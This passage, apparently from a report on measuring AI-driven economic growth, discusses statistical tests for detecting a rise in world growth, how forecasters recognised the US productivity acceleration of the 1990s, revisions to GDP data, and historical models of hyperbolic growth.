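One way to separate new growth from recovery is to measure growth from the old peak or the old trend, whichever is higher. By this measure, US growth was about 2% in 1941 and 17% in both 1942 and 1943, which excludes the recovery from the Depression but still counts the war boom. Growth in the Emirates would be slightly below zero in 2027.

But analysts have to choose the trend, and small differences in its growth rate compound. Nine years after a peak, a trend of 2% annual growth is about 20% above the peak, and a 3% trend is about 30% above it. The starting point also matters, because a peak often comes at the end of an unsustainable boom, and a trend line drawn from such a peak will remain too high.

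The more serious problem is that a trend rule depends on lost output coming back. Suppose a banking crisis permanently removes 10% of output, and AI then raises growth from 3% to 6%. Output would take almost four years to return to the old trend line, and until then the rule would misclassify the doubling of growth as recovery. At 30% growth, output would cross the line within the first year, so the delay matters mainly for modest accelerations, which are already the hardest to detect.

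The other option is to require fast growth for several years. With a 15% threshold, a five-year average would exclude the American war boom, since growth averaged 14% in its best five years, 1940 to 1944. A three-year average would include it, because growth averaged 17.9% from 1941 to 1943. Requiring several years of growth delays detection until enough data is available.

Requiring fast growth to last five years can't replace the peak rule, because some rebounds last longer than that. Japan's output grew by an average of 10.9% a year from 1948 to 1952, enough to pass a five-year test with a 10% threshold, but in 1952 it was still below its 1943 level. Five-year growth should therefore be measured from the highest annual output reached before the five years began. Even then, recovery from a long stagnation can pass a test with a low threshold. If world output stood still for five years and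 then took five more to return to a 3% trend, growth over the second five years would average 6.1% a year.

Neither a five-year average measured from the earlier peak nor a comparison with the old trend seems worth adding to a 30% threshold for world output. For thresholds between 6% and 15%, or for any single country, the five-year average would remove most rebounds without requiring agreement on a trend. The trend comparison is then more useful as a figure published beside the result than as a condition for passing, because its outcome depends heavily on whether the lost output was ever going to return.

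## How long would a change in the growth trend take to show?

If AI raised world growth from 3% to 13%, a single year's figures would show it, but ordinary variation could hide a rise from 3% to 4% for 20 years or more. The wait depends on the size of the rise relative to the usual swings in growth, and doubling the rise cuts the wait to about a quarter.

### How much world growth varies

The standard deviation measures how far growth in a typical year is from the average. Serial correlation measures how closely each year's growth follows the previous year's, on a scale from −1 to 1. At zero, last year's growth doesn't help predict this year's. The table gives both for the World Bank series at market exchange rates, using the annual figures in Worldometer's *Global Real GDP (Infation Adjusted, "Constant") 1960-2023*.

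| Period | Average growth | Standard deviation (percentage points) | Serial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962–2023 | 3.4% | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| 1962–2019 | 3.5% | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 1981–2019 | 3.0% | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The pandemic raises the standard deviation but lowers the correlation, because a very bad year came just before a very good one. The 0.4 in the middle row partly reflects the slowdown after 1973. MacroScan's *World Economy* puts growth at 5.4% a year from 1961 to 1973 and 2.9% from 1973 to 1984. In a series that covers both periods, most of the early years are above average and consecutive, which looks like persistence. Within the later period, growth in one year is only weakly related to growth in the next.

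Growth also varies more in some periods than in others. *Will the 2010s be viewed as a period of global growth* (2019), from the British research institute NIESR, pointed out that growth varied much less from year to year in the 2010s than in the 2000s. From 2011 to 2019, the standard deviation of growth was only 0.3 percentage points. Output then fell by 2.9% in 2020, which put growth about 20 standard deviations below its 2011–2019 average, and growth in 2021 was 11 standard deviations above that average. An analyst who based a test for acceleration on the 2010s alone would have been almost certain that the growth trend had accelerated in 2021.

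Large falls in output are rare, and there have been no booms of similar size. Output per person fell only in 1975, 1982, 1991, 2009 and 2020, by between 0.4% and 3.8%, according to FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for the World*. Growth in total output has passed 5% only twice since 1973, in 1976 and 2021, both times after a slump. A year of growth above 5% without a slump before it would therefore be more unusual than the standard deviation suggests.

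### Does a good year last?

Suppose trend growth is 3% and output grows by 5% this year. The extra two points might be a passing deviation, a permanent gain in the level of output, or the start of faster trend growth. Output is the same in all three cases in the first year and differs only in later years.

| What the 5% year turns out to be | Output after five years (start = 100) |
|---|---|
| A passing deviation from the trend | 115.9 |
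| A permanent gain, with growth back at 3% | 118.2 |
| A rise in trend growth to 5% | 127.6 |

Economists have argued for decades about whether shocks to output pass or stay. If they pass, output moves around a fixed trend line:

ln Yₜ = a + g·t + uₜ

Here Yₜ is output in year t, g is trend growth and uₜ is a temporary deviation that fades. If shocks stay, each year starts from wherever the last one ended:

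ln Yₜ = ln Yₜ₋₁ + g + εₜ

This series has a unit root, so called because the coefficient on last year's level is one. A positive shock εₜ permanently raises the level of output, but growth then returns to g.

Nelson and Plosser (1982), in *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series*, tested 14 long American series, including output, and could reject a unit root only for the unemployment rate. Their result suggested that recessions and booms move output permanently, although such tests do not reliably distinguish a permanent shock from one that fades slowly.

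Perron (1989) replied in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* that one break in an otherwise stable trend can make the usual tests indicate a unit root that isn't there. He allowed for a drop in level at the crash of 1929 and, in post-war quarterly output, for a slower trend after 1973. With those breaks included, he rejected the unit root for 11 of the 14 series and for quarterly output. Zivot and Andrews (1992) objected that Perron had chosen his break dates after looking at the data. When they made the choice of date part of the test, the evidence against a unit root weakened for several series.

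This argument affects how to interpret a few years of high growth. If Perron is right, most shocks fade and trends change only once or twice in a century. An AI acceleration would be one of these rare breaks, and the gains from a good year without a break would soon reverse. If Nelson and Plosser are right, output may stay high for decades after a run of luck, so only growth that stays high, not a high level of output, is evidence that trend growth has changed.

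The evidence is thinner for the world as a whole. *Worldwide Persistence, Business Cycles, and Economic Growth* (1990) reports "substantial persistence in world aggregates", but with large differences between countries. World output has not followed a single trend line. In the FRED series, output per person grew by 3.1% a year from 1960 to 1973 and by 1.5% a year from then to 2024. If the earlier trend had continued, output per person in 2024 would have been more than twice its actual level. Either a unit root or a single break in 1973 could produce that path.

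### The waiting time

Suppose trend growth rises permanently by δ percentage points. An analyst who knows the old average compares it with average growth over the n years since the change. If growth varies independently from year to year with standard deviation σ, the n-year average has standard deviation σ/√n, called its standard error.

The analyst wants to raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time. The observed average must then lie at least 1.96 standard errors from the old one. But if the true rise were exactly that large, luck would carry the average past the line only half the time. To pass it 80% of the time (80% power, in statisticians' terms), the true rise must be larger by another 0.84 standard errors. Adding the two gives:

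δ = 2.8σ/√n

and solving for n gives the wait in years:

n ≈ (2.8σ/δ)²

The table uses the three standard deviations found above. It rounds to the nearest year, with a minimum of one.

| Rise in trend growth | σ = 1.2 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 11 years | 18 years | 23 years |
| 2 points | 3 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| 3 points | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 5 points | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
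| 10 points | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |

One year of data is enough to detect a rise in growth of more than 2.8σ, which is between 3.4 and 4.8 percentage points depending on which of the three standard deviations is used. Growth of about 8% would therefore be detectable within a year. A rise from 3% to 30% is 16 times the largest standard deviation, so ordinary noise is irrelevant to detecting growth at the 30% threshold, though it matters a great deal for the smaller accelerations that many economists find more plausible.

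Serial correlation lengthens the wait. If a fast year makes the next one likely to be fast as well, two good years in a row carry less information than two independent ones. With a correlation of ρ between neighbouring years, fading at the same rate over longer gaps, the wait grows by a factor of roughly:

(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

At a correlation of ρ = 0.3, the factor is 1.86, which lengthens an 18-year wait to 33 years. With the correlations found in the data, a one-point rise would take 17 years to show using the 1981–2019 figures, 34 years using 1962–2023 and 41 years using 1962–2019. A three-point rise would take two, four and five years, respectively. The 41-year estimate is probably too high, because the slowdown after 1973 inflates the correlation for 1962–2019.

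The formula also assumes that shocks to output last. The serial correlation of growth is positive, whereas it would be −0.5 if every deviation from the trend vanished within a year. In that case, a slow year would usually follow a fast one, and averages would stabilize much sooner. With σ at 1.5, an analyst who knew the old trend line could then detect a one-point rise in about four years.

Other complications mostly make the wait longer:

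- Nobody knows the old average exactly. If the analyst estimates it from 40 earlier years, the 18-year wait becomes 32. With fewer than 18 earlier years, no wait is long enough.
- Growth may rise gradually. If it rises by half a point each year and σ is 1.5, the change takes about six years to show, and by then growth is already three points higher.
- People look at the figures every year. Testing at the 5% level ten times as the data come in raises the chance of a false alarm to about 19%, so a fair test needs a stricter line.

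Quarterly data don't help much. They give four times as many figures, but the precision of an average growth rate depends mainly on how many years it covers.

### Searching for a break at an unknown date

The waiting time is for an analyst who knows when the change began. In practice the date is part of the question. Did AI start to raise growth when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, or when firms began to use AI agents for whole tasks? An analyst who tries several dates and reports the best one will find breaks that are only luck. Bai and Perron (1998), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, set out a standard method that allows for the search. Applied to average growth, one version works like this:

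1. Choose the shortest stretch of years that may lie between two breaks, commonly 15% of the data.
2. Split the series at every permitted date. For each split, calculate average growth on either side and add up the squared distances of the years from their own side's average. The split with the smallest total is the best candidate.
3. Compare that total with the total for a single average over all years. The improvement gives an F statistic. For a date chosen in advance, F has to exceed about 3.8 at the 5% level. For the best of many dates it has to exceed about 8.6.
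4. If the break passes, search each of the two stretches for another, and stop when no further break passes.

In the World Bank figures for 1962–2023, average growth fell from 5.3% to 3.0% after 1973. Testing for a break at that point gives an F-statistic of about 24. Correcting for a serial correlation of 0.2 would lower it to about 16, still well above the critical value. This break was easy to detect because growth fell by 2.3 percentage points and the later period covers 50 years.

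An AI acceleration would be harder to detect. The higher threshold for F alone could lengthen the wait by up to 80%. The minimum length for the stretch of data on either side of a break can also delay detection, even when the change is large. In annual data starting in 1961, a method that sets this minimum at 15% of the data could not date a break to 2027 until the 2038 figures were available. Cutting the minimum to 5% would bring that forward to 2030 but raise the threshold for F.

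The method can also give wrong answers. A search that allows only one break would probably place it in 1973 and miss a later acceleration. A gradual rise has no single break date, so the estimated date may be years away from when the rise began. Outliers such as 2020 and 2021 add squared error that can hide a real change, and outliers near the end of the data can be mistaken for one.

A break may also appear well before the event that was supposed to cause it. Ziółko, Niedziałkowski and Szyma (2026), in *The Digital-Energy Recomposition of the Kitchin Cycle*, studied the correlation between US investment in information technology and GDP growth. They first divided the data into eras by hand, with an "AI Era" beginning in 2021. The change at that boundary was not significant after they corrected for multiple tests. When they searched for a break without fixing the date in advance, they found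 one in the third quarter of 2014, when the correlation fell from 0.45 to −0.12. Their test concerns a correlation, not a growth rate, but it shows how easily a change that began earlier can be attributed to AI.

### Testing for growth that keeps speeding up

If AI-driven growth feeds on itself, as many forecasts of explosive growth assume, the growth rate would keep rising instead of moving to a new constant level. Phillips, Shi and Yu (2015), in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles*, developed a test for this kind of self-reinforcing rise in asset prices. It starts from a regression of each period's change in a series y on the previous level:

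Δyₜ = α + β·yₜ₋₁ + noise

If β is negative, the series tends to fall back after a rise. If β is zero, it has a unit root. If β is positive, the series rises faster the higher it gets, which the test treats as explosive. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Set a minimum number of observations for the regression. The authors' rule gives about 15 years for 65 years of annual data.
2. For a given final year, run the regression over every window that ends in that year and is at least as long as the minimum. Keep the largest test statistic for β.
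3. Move the final year forward by one and repeat.
4. Compare each result with the values that simulated unit-root series produce. An explosive episode begins when the statistic passes that line and ends when it drops back below.

The test would be useless if applied directly to world output, because it would count ordinary growth as explosive. Output that grows by 3% a year adds more each year as its level rises, so β is 0.03. The analyst has to use the logarithm of output instead, which rises in a straight line whenever growth is constant, whether at 3% or 30%. A switch from 3% to 30% might trigger the test for a time, but the test is designed to detect a growth rate that keeps rising, not one above a given threshold.

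The test suits asset prices better than output. Phillips, Shi and Yu applied it to 1,680 monthly observations of the American stock market, whereas the World Bank series has fewer than 70 annual ones. The simulated series they used for comparison have little steady upward drift, but the logarithm of world output rises by about 0.03 a year. An analyst would have to remove that trend or run new simulations. Rebounds and changes in volatility can also cause false alarms.

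The test might not give much warning either. If growth started at 3% and each year's rate was 1.25 times the previous year's, growth would reach 7.3% after four years, higher than in any year since 1960, and about 28% after ten. Anyone reading the annual figures would notice the change by the fourth or fifth year. The test would be more useful afterwards, for judging whether growth had settled at a high rate or was still speeding up.

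### The American acceleration of the 1990s

The best precedent for recognising faster growth as it happens is the rise in US productivity growth in the mid-1990s. Kahn and Rich, in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, put growth in output per hour outside farming at close to 3% a year from 1948 to 1973, 1.5% from 1973 to 1995 and about 3% again from 1996. Forecasters were slow to accept the change. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, collected long-run estimates published early each year by two government bodies and a survey of private forecasters.

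| Estimated long-run productivity growth (% a year) | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

In 1997, with the acceleration already under way, all three estimates were at or slightly below their 1995 levels. Most of the increase in the estimates came in 2000, about five years after growth picked up. The slowdown of the 1970s took about as long to recognize. The Council of Economic Advisers put trend growth at 2.8% in 1970 and still at 2.4% in 1974, and did not cut its estimate to 1.5% until 1979.

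This is roughly what the waiting-time formula predicts. Edge and colleagues note that the standard deviation of annual productivity growth is about as large as the shifts in its trend. With σ equal to δ, the formula gives a wait of nearly eight years. Even in 2004, a test for a single break in the whole post-war series gave a p-value of about 10% for the nonfarm sector, which is not significant by the usual standard. For the business sector including farms, the p-value was about 1%. A single-break test is poorly suited to a trend that fell and then recovered, so these results probably understate the evidence of a change in trend.

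Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, suspected an acceleration earlier than most. In September 1996 he argued against raising interest rates, partly because he thought the official figures understated productivity. Profits were rising although firms were hardly raising prices, which was hard to explain if workers weren't producing more per hour. He turned out to be right, but he could not have learned this from the productivity series. Kahn and Rich make a similar point about the early optimists in general, who seem to have based their views on something other than the productivity data.

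Edge and colleagues found that a very simple rule reproduces how forecasters learned:

new estimate = old estimate + λ × (latest growth − old estimate)

With λ set at 0.115 a year, the estimated trend rises by only 0.115 points if productivity growth is one percentage point above it for a year. A small adjustment makes sense because most surprises are noise. But after a lasting change in the trend, the estimate takes almost six years to close half of the gap to the new trend and 13 years to close 80% of it.

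Part of the delay came from bad data. The official estimate of productivity growth in 1996 was 0.7% in January 1997 and 2.5% two years later. The 1.8-point revision was larger than the acceleration forecasters were trying to find. Edge and colleagues conclude that economists didn't raise their estimates earlier because the figures available through 1998 showed no acceleration.

Even with better data, forecasters would still have taken years to recognise the new trend. When Edge and colleagues applied their rule to the figures as they stood in 2004, the estimate for 1997 was 1.7% instead of 1.0%, but it had risen only to 2.0% by 2001.

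Kahn and Rich got faster results by combining several data series. In a standard growth model, output per hour, real pay per hour and consumption per hour worked share a long-run trend, though their short-run movements differ. Kahn and Rich modelled this trend as switching between a fast and a slow regime, used hours worked to help filter out the business cycle, and calculated the probability of being in each regime. They estimated trend growth at 2.9% in the fast regime and 1.3% in the slow one, and dated the return to fast growth to 1997.

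To find out what the model would have shown at the time, they ran it on the data available each August. The probability of the fast regime rose distinctly in 1998 and by 1999 was almost as high as the estimate made with hindsight. Productivity figures alone did not provide enough evidence of a regime change, as Kahn and Rich (2003) had already found in *Tracking the New Economy*.

Their result is encouraging for anyone hoping to detect an AI acceleration early, but they designed the model with hindsight. They already knew that the trend had changed and that two growth rates described the post-war record well. A jump to a growth rate never seen before would match neither rate. The model also assumes that pay follows productivity in the long run. If AI did much of the work that people now do, pay could lag far behind output, and this extra evidence might then be misleading.

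The model's later record was also worse. For about a year from mid-2005, its estimates pointed to a possible return to slow growth. Revisions to pay data then removed that signal, and by November 2006 the model's estimated probability of the slow regime was below 5%. Kahn and Rich called the episode a false alarm. Yet Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella, in *Following the Trend*, find a significant decline in long-run US growth that probably began before the Great Recession of 2007–09, and they attribute it mainly to labour productivity. The original signal may therefore have been right. Economists face the same problem in judging whether the rise in US productivity growth since 2022 is a change in trend. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* attributes the rise to firms shedding surplus workers.

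### How far the figures themselves move

Statistical agencies publish early estimates from incomplete data and revise them as more arrives. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis finds that its first estimate of annualised quarterly GDP growth differs from its third, published two months later, by an average of about 0.6 percentage points in either direction, and from the latest figures by about 1.2 points. A first report of 4% growth could easily become 3% or 5%. Over four quarters some of the errors cancel, and if they were independent, the average error in annual growth would be about 0.6 points.

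World figures move too, although part of the movement comes from forecasts and not revisions. The IMF's number for world growth in 2025 changed as follows:

| Published | World growth in 2025 |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2.8% |
| July 2025 | 3.0% |
| October 2025 | 3.2% |
| April 2026 | 3.4% |
| October 2026 | 3.5% |

In April 2025 the IMF cut its forecast by half a point because of that month's tariff shock. Three months later the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2025* (2025) raised it, partly because firms were bringing purchases forward to avoid tariffs. The 3.2% in The Sofia Globe's *IMF October 2025 World Economic Outlook* (2025) was still a forecast, since the year had almost three months left. The increase from 3.2% to 3.5% therefore combines a forecast error with revisions to data. Only the last 0.1 points, added between April and October 2026, came entirely after the IMF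 had published a full-year estimate.

The growth figure for 2024 is a clearer example of revision. In October 2025, at least nine months after 2024 ended, the IMF put it at 3.3%. A year later, Business Standard (2026) reported that growth had averaged 3.5% over the previous two years. Since growth in 2025 was also 3.5%, the figure for 2024 must now be about 3.5%, an upward revision of about 0.2 percentage points.

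Random revisions of this size would hardly matter. Adding independent errors of 0.3 points to a standard deviation of 1.5 lengthens the wait by only 4%. Errors in the same direction every year matter more, because averaging over more years does not remove them. If statisticians missed 0.3 points of the extra growth every year, a real one-point acceleration would look like 0.7 points, and the 18-year wait would become 36 years.

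A change of method can also create an apparent acceleration. In late 1999 American statisticians changed how they measured GDP, which added 0.4 percentage points to annual growth for 1987–94 and 0.2 points for 1995–98. Comparing the new figures for 1995–98 with the old figures for earlier years would have shown 0.2 points of acceleration that came only from the method. Within the new series, the acceleration was 0.2 points smaller than in the old one, because the revision raised growth more in the earlier years. Any test for an AI acceleration should therefore use the same edition of the data for all years.

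## Has world output accelerated before?

World output has accelerated before, from growth of about 0.1% a year or less in antiquity to about 3% a year since 1900. Researchers disagree about whether growth has risen steadily with the size of the economy for thousands of years or rose once, in the Industrial Revolution. The first pattern suggests that growth may rise above today's 3%, while the second gives much less reason to expect another rise.

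### How historians estimate early output

Nobody recorded world output before modern times, so historians estimate it by multiplying estimated population by estimated income per person. Maddison did this for AD 1, 1000, 1500 and several later dates. In 1998 the economist J. Bradford DeLong extended Maddison's figures back to one million BC.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, combines Maddison's income estimates with population estimates that come mostly from McEvedy and Jones's *Atlas of World Population History*. His main series starts in 10,000 BC with 4 million people. He assumes each had an income of $400 a year at 1990 prices, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence, which makes world output $1.6 billion. By 2019 it is $73.6 trillion. The growth rates below are calculated from his series.

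| Period | Output growth per year | Population | Output per person | Years for output to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 0.005% | 0.004% | 0.00% | 15,000 |
| 5000–1000 BC | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.00% | 1,160 |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 0.13% | 0.12% | 0.01% | 550 |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% | 0.05% | 0.00% | 1,630 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% | 0.10% | 0.06% | 420 |
| 1500–1700 | 0.19% | 0.16% | 0.03% | 370 |
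| 1700–1820 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 130 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 83 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 33 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 39 |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.9% | 14 |
| 1973–2019 | 3.4% | 1.5% | 1.9% | 21 |

Before 1820, most growth in world output came from population growth. Even in 1820, the average person's income was less than twice the subsistence level.

Published population estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but later authors copied or adjusted earlier ones, so this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. Roodman takes his margins of error from HYDE, a database for climate modelling. These margins are 1% either way for 2000, 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC. HYDE's compilers don't say how confident they are in these ranges.

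Errors of this size can change how the early growth rates rank. If output in AD 1000 was 30% above the estimate, growth over the previous thousand years was 0.07% a year instead of 0.04%. That is higher than the rate for 5000–1000 BC, and it would make the apparent slowdown after AD 1 smaller.

The income figures are even less certain. DeLong inferred early incomes from population growth, using the relationship between the two from the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War. He estimated that average income rose from $404 to $494 between AD 1 and 1000, while Maddison later estimated that it fell from $467 to $453. Roodman filled the gaps between Maddison's dates by assuming that income rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income falling after the Black Death, although historians think it rose in Europe. With either method, the early output figures depend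 largely on population estimates.

World output has clearly accelerated. Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, a review of Davidson's report, cites an argument by the economist Lant Pritchett that needs no ancient data. People cannot survive below a certain income, which limits how fast income can have grown in the past. In Roodman's series, world income per person was $884 in 1870 and grew by 1.3% a year over the next four decades. If it had grown that fast before 1870, people in 1700 would have had about $100 a year, far too little to live on.

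### Why growth might rise with the size of the economy

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained the acceleration by the number of people available to have ideas. The argument has four steps:

1. Output depends on technology, the number of people and a fixed amount of land.
2. Each person has the same small chance of a useful idea, and everyone can use an idea once someone has had it. Technology therefore improves faster when there are more people.
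3. Better technology raises output, and while people live near subsistence, population grows until it absorbs the extra output.
4. Population therefore grows faster the larger it is.

Kremer tested this on population estimates going back to one million BC and found that the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to population. He also compared five regions that had been isolated from one another since the end of the last ice age. According to Davidson, the ranking of the regions by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BC. Chance would produce a perfect match once in 120 times. This evidence is suggestive, but with only five regions, the match could be explained by some other advantage of large landmasses.

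The same mechanism can work through investment. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) gives the example of an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. The economy can now invest four times as much, so in the next generation it adds four units to each input, raising each from two to six, and output rises to 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

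### How output reaches infinity at a finite date

A single equation describes growth of this kind:

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Here Y is output and a is a positive constant. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, aY^b. If b is zero, growth is constant. If b is above zero, growth rises with output, and the solution is:

Y(t) = (Y₀^(−b) − abt)^(−1/b)

where Y₀ is output at the start. The bracket shrinks as time passes and reaches zero at

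t = 1/(b·g₀)

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. At that moment output is infinite. This is hyperbolic growth.

The table shows an economy that starts with 3% growth and has b = 0.55, which is Roodman's estimate for the world.

| Output (start = 1) | Growth rate at that point | Years since the start | Years to the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 0 | 19.2 |
| 2 | 4.4% | 19.2 | 13.1 |
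| 4 | 6.4% | 32.3 | 9.0 |
| 8 | 9.4% | 41.3 | 6.1 |
| 16 | 13.8% | 47.4 | 4.2 |
| 32 | 20.2% | 51.6 | 2.9 |
| 64 | 29.5% | 54.5 | 2.0 |
| 1,024 | 136% | 59.3 | 0.4 |

Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or 1.46, so each doubling takes only 68.3% as long as the one before. The times add up to a finite total:

19.2 + 13.1 + 9.0 + … = 19.2/(1 − 0.683) = 60.6 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into 61 years. At a constant growth rate of 3%, each doubling would take 23 years, so the total time would have no limit.

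Real output can't become infinite, so the equation must stop describing the economy some time before that date. The best-known equation of this kind comes from a 1960 article by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, who fitted a hyperbola to world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They seem to have chosen the day as a joke. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

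Other researchers have fitted similar curves to output. In *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution*, Korotayev finds that up to the 1970s world population followed a hyperbola and world GDP followed a squared hyperbola, proportional to 1/(T − t)² for some end date T. A squared hyperbola corresponds to b = 0.5 in the equation above, close to Roodman's estimate.

### Hanson's growth phases

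Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted the record without any hyperbola. He treated world output as the sum of several economies, each growing at its own constant rate:

Y(t) = c₁·2^(t/T₁) + c₂·2^(t/T₂) + …

where each T is a doubling time and each c sets how large that economy was at the start. The fast-growing ones begin very small, and total growth speeds up when one of them overtakes the rest. Hanson also tried a version with three phases and an extra number for each changeover that sets how abrupt it is.

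| Phase | Doubling time, four phases | Largest from | Doubling time, three phases | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The average error was 1.8% with four phases and 1.7% with three, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. This advantage comes partly from flexibility, since the four-phase version has eight adjustable numbers to fit 54 data points and a hyperbola has about three.

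Hanson preferred the three-phase version and used it to guess at a fourth phase. Counting the growth of animal brains before humans as an earlier phase, he found each new doubling time was about 150 to 240 times shorter than the last. Dividing the latest doubling time, 6.3 years, by those factors gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new phase within the next century, with a doubling time of days instead of years.

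The word "weakly" is fair because the estimate rests on three ratios, one of which concerns brains rather than output. The same calculation on the four-phase version gives doubling times from 18 days to four years, and doubling in four years takes only 19% growth a year.

The three-phase version has also matched later data poorly. Its growth rate at a changeover is the average of the old and new phases' rates, or about 5.5% a year for the 2020 changeover. Actual growth around 2020 was closer to 3%.

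### Roodman's random hyperbola

Roodman's model adds chance to hyperbolic growth, so that a plague or a lucky invention can shift the whole later path:

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y·Y^(1+B))dW

The first term is the hyperbolic equation again, with s in place of a and B in place of b. The second allows for a steady loss or gain. The third adds random shocks, where σ sets their size and W follows a random walk.

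The model's estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, when fitted to 35 observations from 10,000 BC to 2019. The median simulated path from 2019 output reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. The chance that a path never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10^69. Other choices of data move the median to between 2041 and 2073. Multiplying or dividing all the early figures by their margins of error moves it only to 2043 or 2050, but this shifts every early figure in the same direction, so it is a weak test of the effect of errors that differ from one century to the next.

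These ranges assume that the model is right, but recent growth suggests that it isn't. At the 2019 level of output, the fitted equation implies growth of about 7% a year, roughly double the actual rate. If the equation were restarted from 3% growth with the same B, output would become infinite in about 2080. The predicted date also moves later as years of ordinary growth are added to the data. When Roodman stopped the data in 2000, the median date was 2031, or 2022 with DeLong's figures. Adding the next 19 years of data moved the 2031 date to 2047.

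Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to the data before each date and simulating what came next. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. If the model were right, three results in a row that high would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring. Results since 1960 have been low, and in the fit to the full series, each observation since then ranks lower among the simulated paths than the one before.

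Growth has also been much steadier than in the model. The fitted shocks imply that annual growth today has a standard deviation of about ten percentage points, but in the World Bank series it is 1.7 points. The curve fits the general rise of output over 12,000 years well, but it doesn't fit the suddenness of the Industrial Revolution or the steady growth of the past half-century.

### Did output ever double without warning?

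Christiano's test for an abrupt takeoff, a one-year doubling of output with no four-year doubling before it, has a more general form that works for slower economies. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) reports a search of the historical record, mostly DeLong's data, for any time when output doubled in n years without having previously doubled in 4n years or less. There were two, and both ended by 3000 BC:

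- Between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in 1,000 years. It had never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
- Between 10,000 and 4000 BC, output doubled in 6,000 years, probably without an earlier doubling in 24,000. This was roughly when farming began.

Growth during the Industrial Revolution also stayed within the limit. In Roodman's series, output doubled over about 250 years up to 1771, again over the 100 years to 1871, and again over the 33 years to 1904. Each of the last two doublings was two and a half to three times faster than the one before, which is close to the limit.

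This is some evidence that large accelerations are preceded by warning signs, but the test relies on poor data for the period that matters most. Both exceptions rest on population estimates with margins of error of 75% or more. The estimates for that period are also at least a thousand years apart, so they would not show a doubling that took 300 years and then stopped.

Plagues and wars distort the test the same way slumps distort annual growth. Suppose trend growth is 0.2% a year, so output normally doubles in 347 years. A plague then cuts output by 30%, and recovery to the old level takes a century. Measured from the low point, output doubles in 268 years, though the trend hasn't changed. The plague also delays any doubling already under way, which makes earlier growth look slower.

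AI Impacts found one case like this. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before, but it had fallen between 1100 and 1300. The case would have counted as an exception if output had not doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200.

Noise can also hide real exceptions. If one population estimate is too low and the next is too high, the record shows a fast doubling that never happened. Any later doubling up to four times as fast as the false one will then look like part of a gradual speed-up. Measuring from the previous peak would correct for the slumps but not for this kind of error.

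### One break or a steady rise?

Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argued that the data cannot separate a steady acceleration from a single break at the Industrial Revolution. Roodman's own series supports this. Output rose from $2.0 billion in 5000 BC to $274 billion in 1500, an average of 0.076% a year. At a constant 0.076%, output in AD 1 would have been $88 billion, compared with an estimate of $78 billion. The constant-growth line is never off by more than a factor of 1.9, which is about the margin of error at its worst point.

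Growth may therefore have shown no upward trend for 6,500 years. Davidson, who thinks the feedback from ideas was important, accepts that this is possible.

A positive b for the whole record could also come from a single jump in growth. If growth jumped once, from a low rate in a small economy to a high rate in a large one, a regression would still find that growth rises with output. Davidson describes one of economists' models of such a jump, by Hansen and Prescott, in which limited land holds growth back until technology is good enough for firms to switch to methods that need little land. Growth then rises once, and nothing in the model makes it keep rising.

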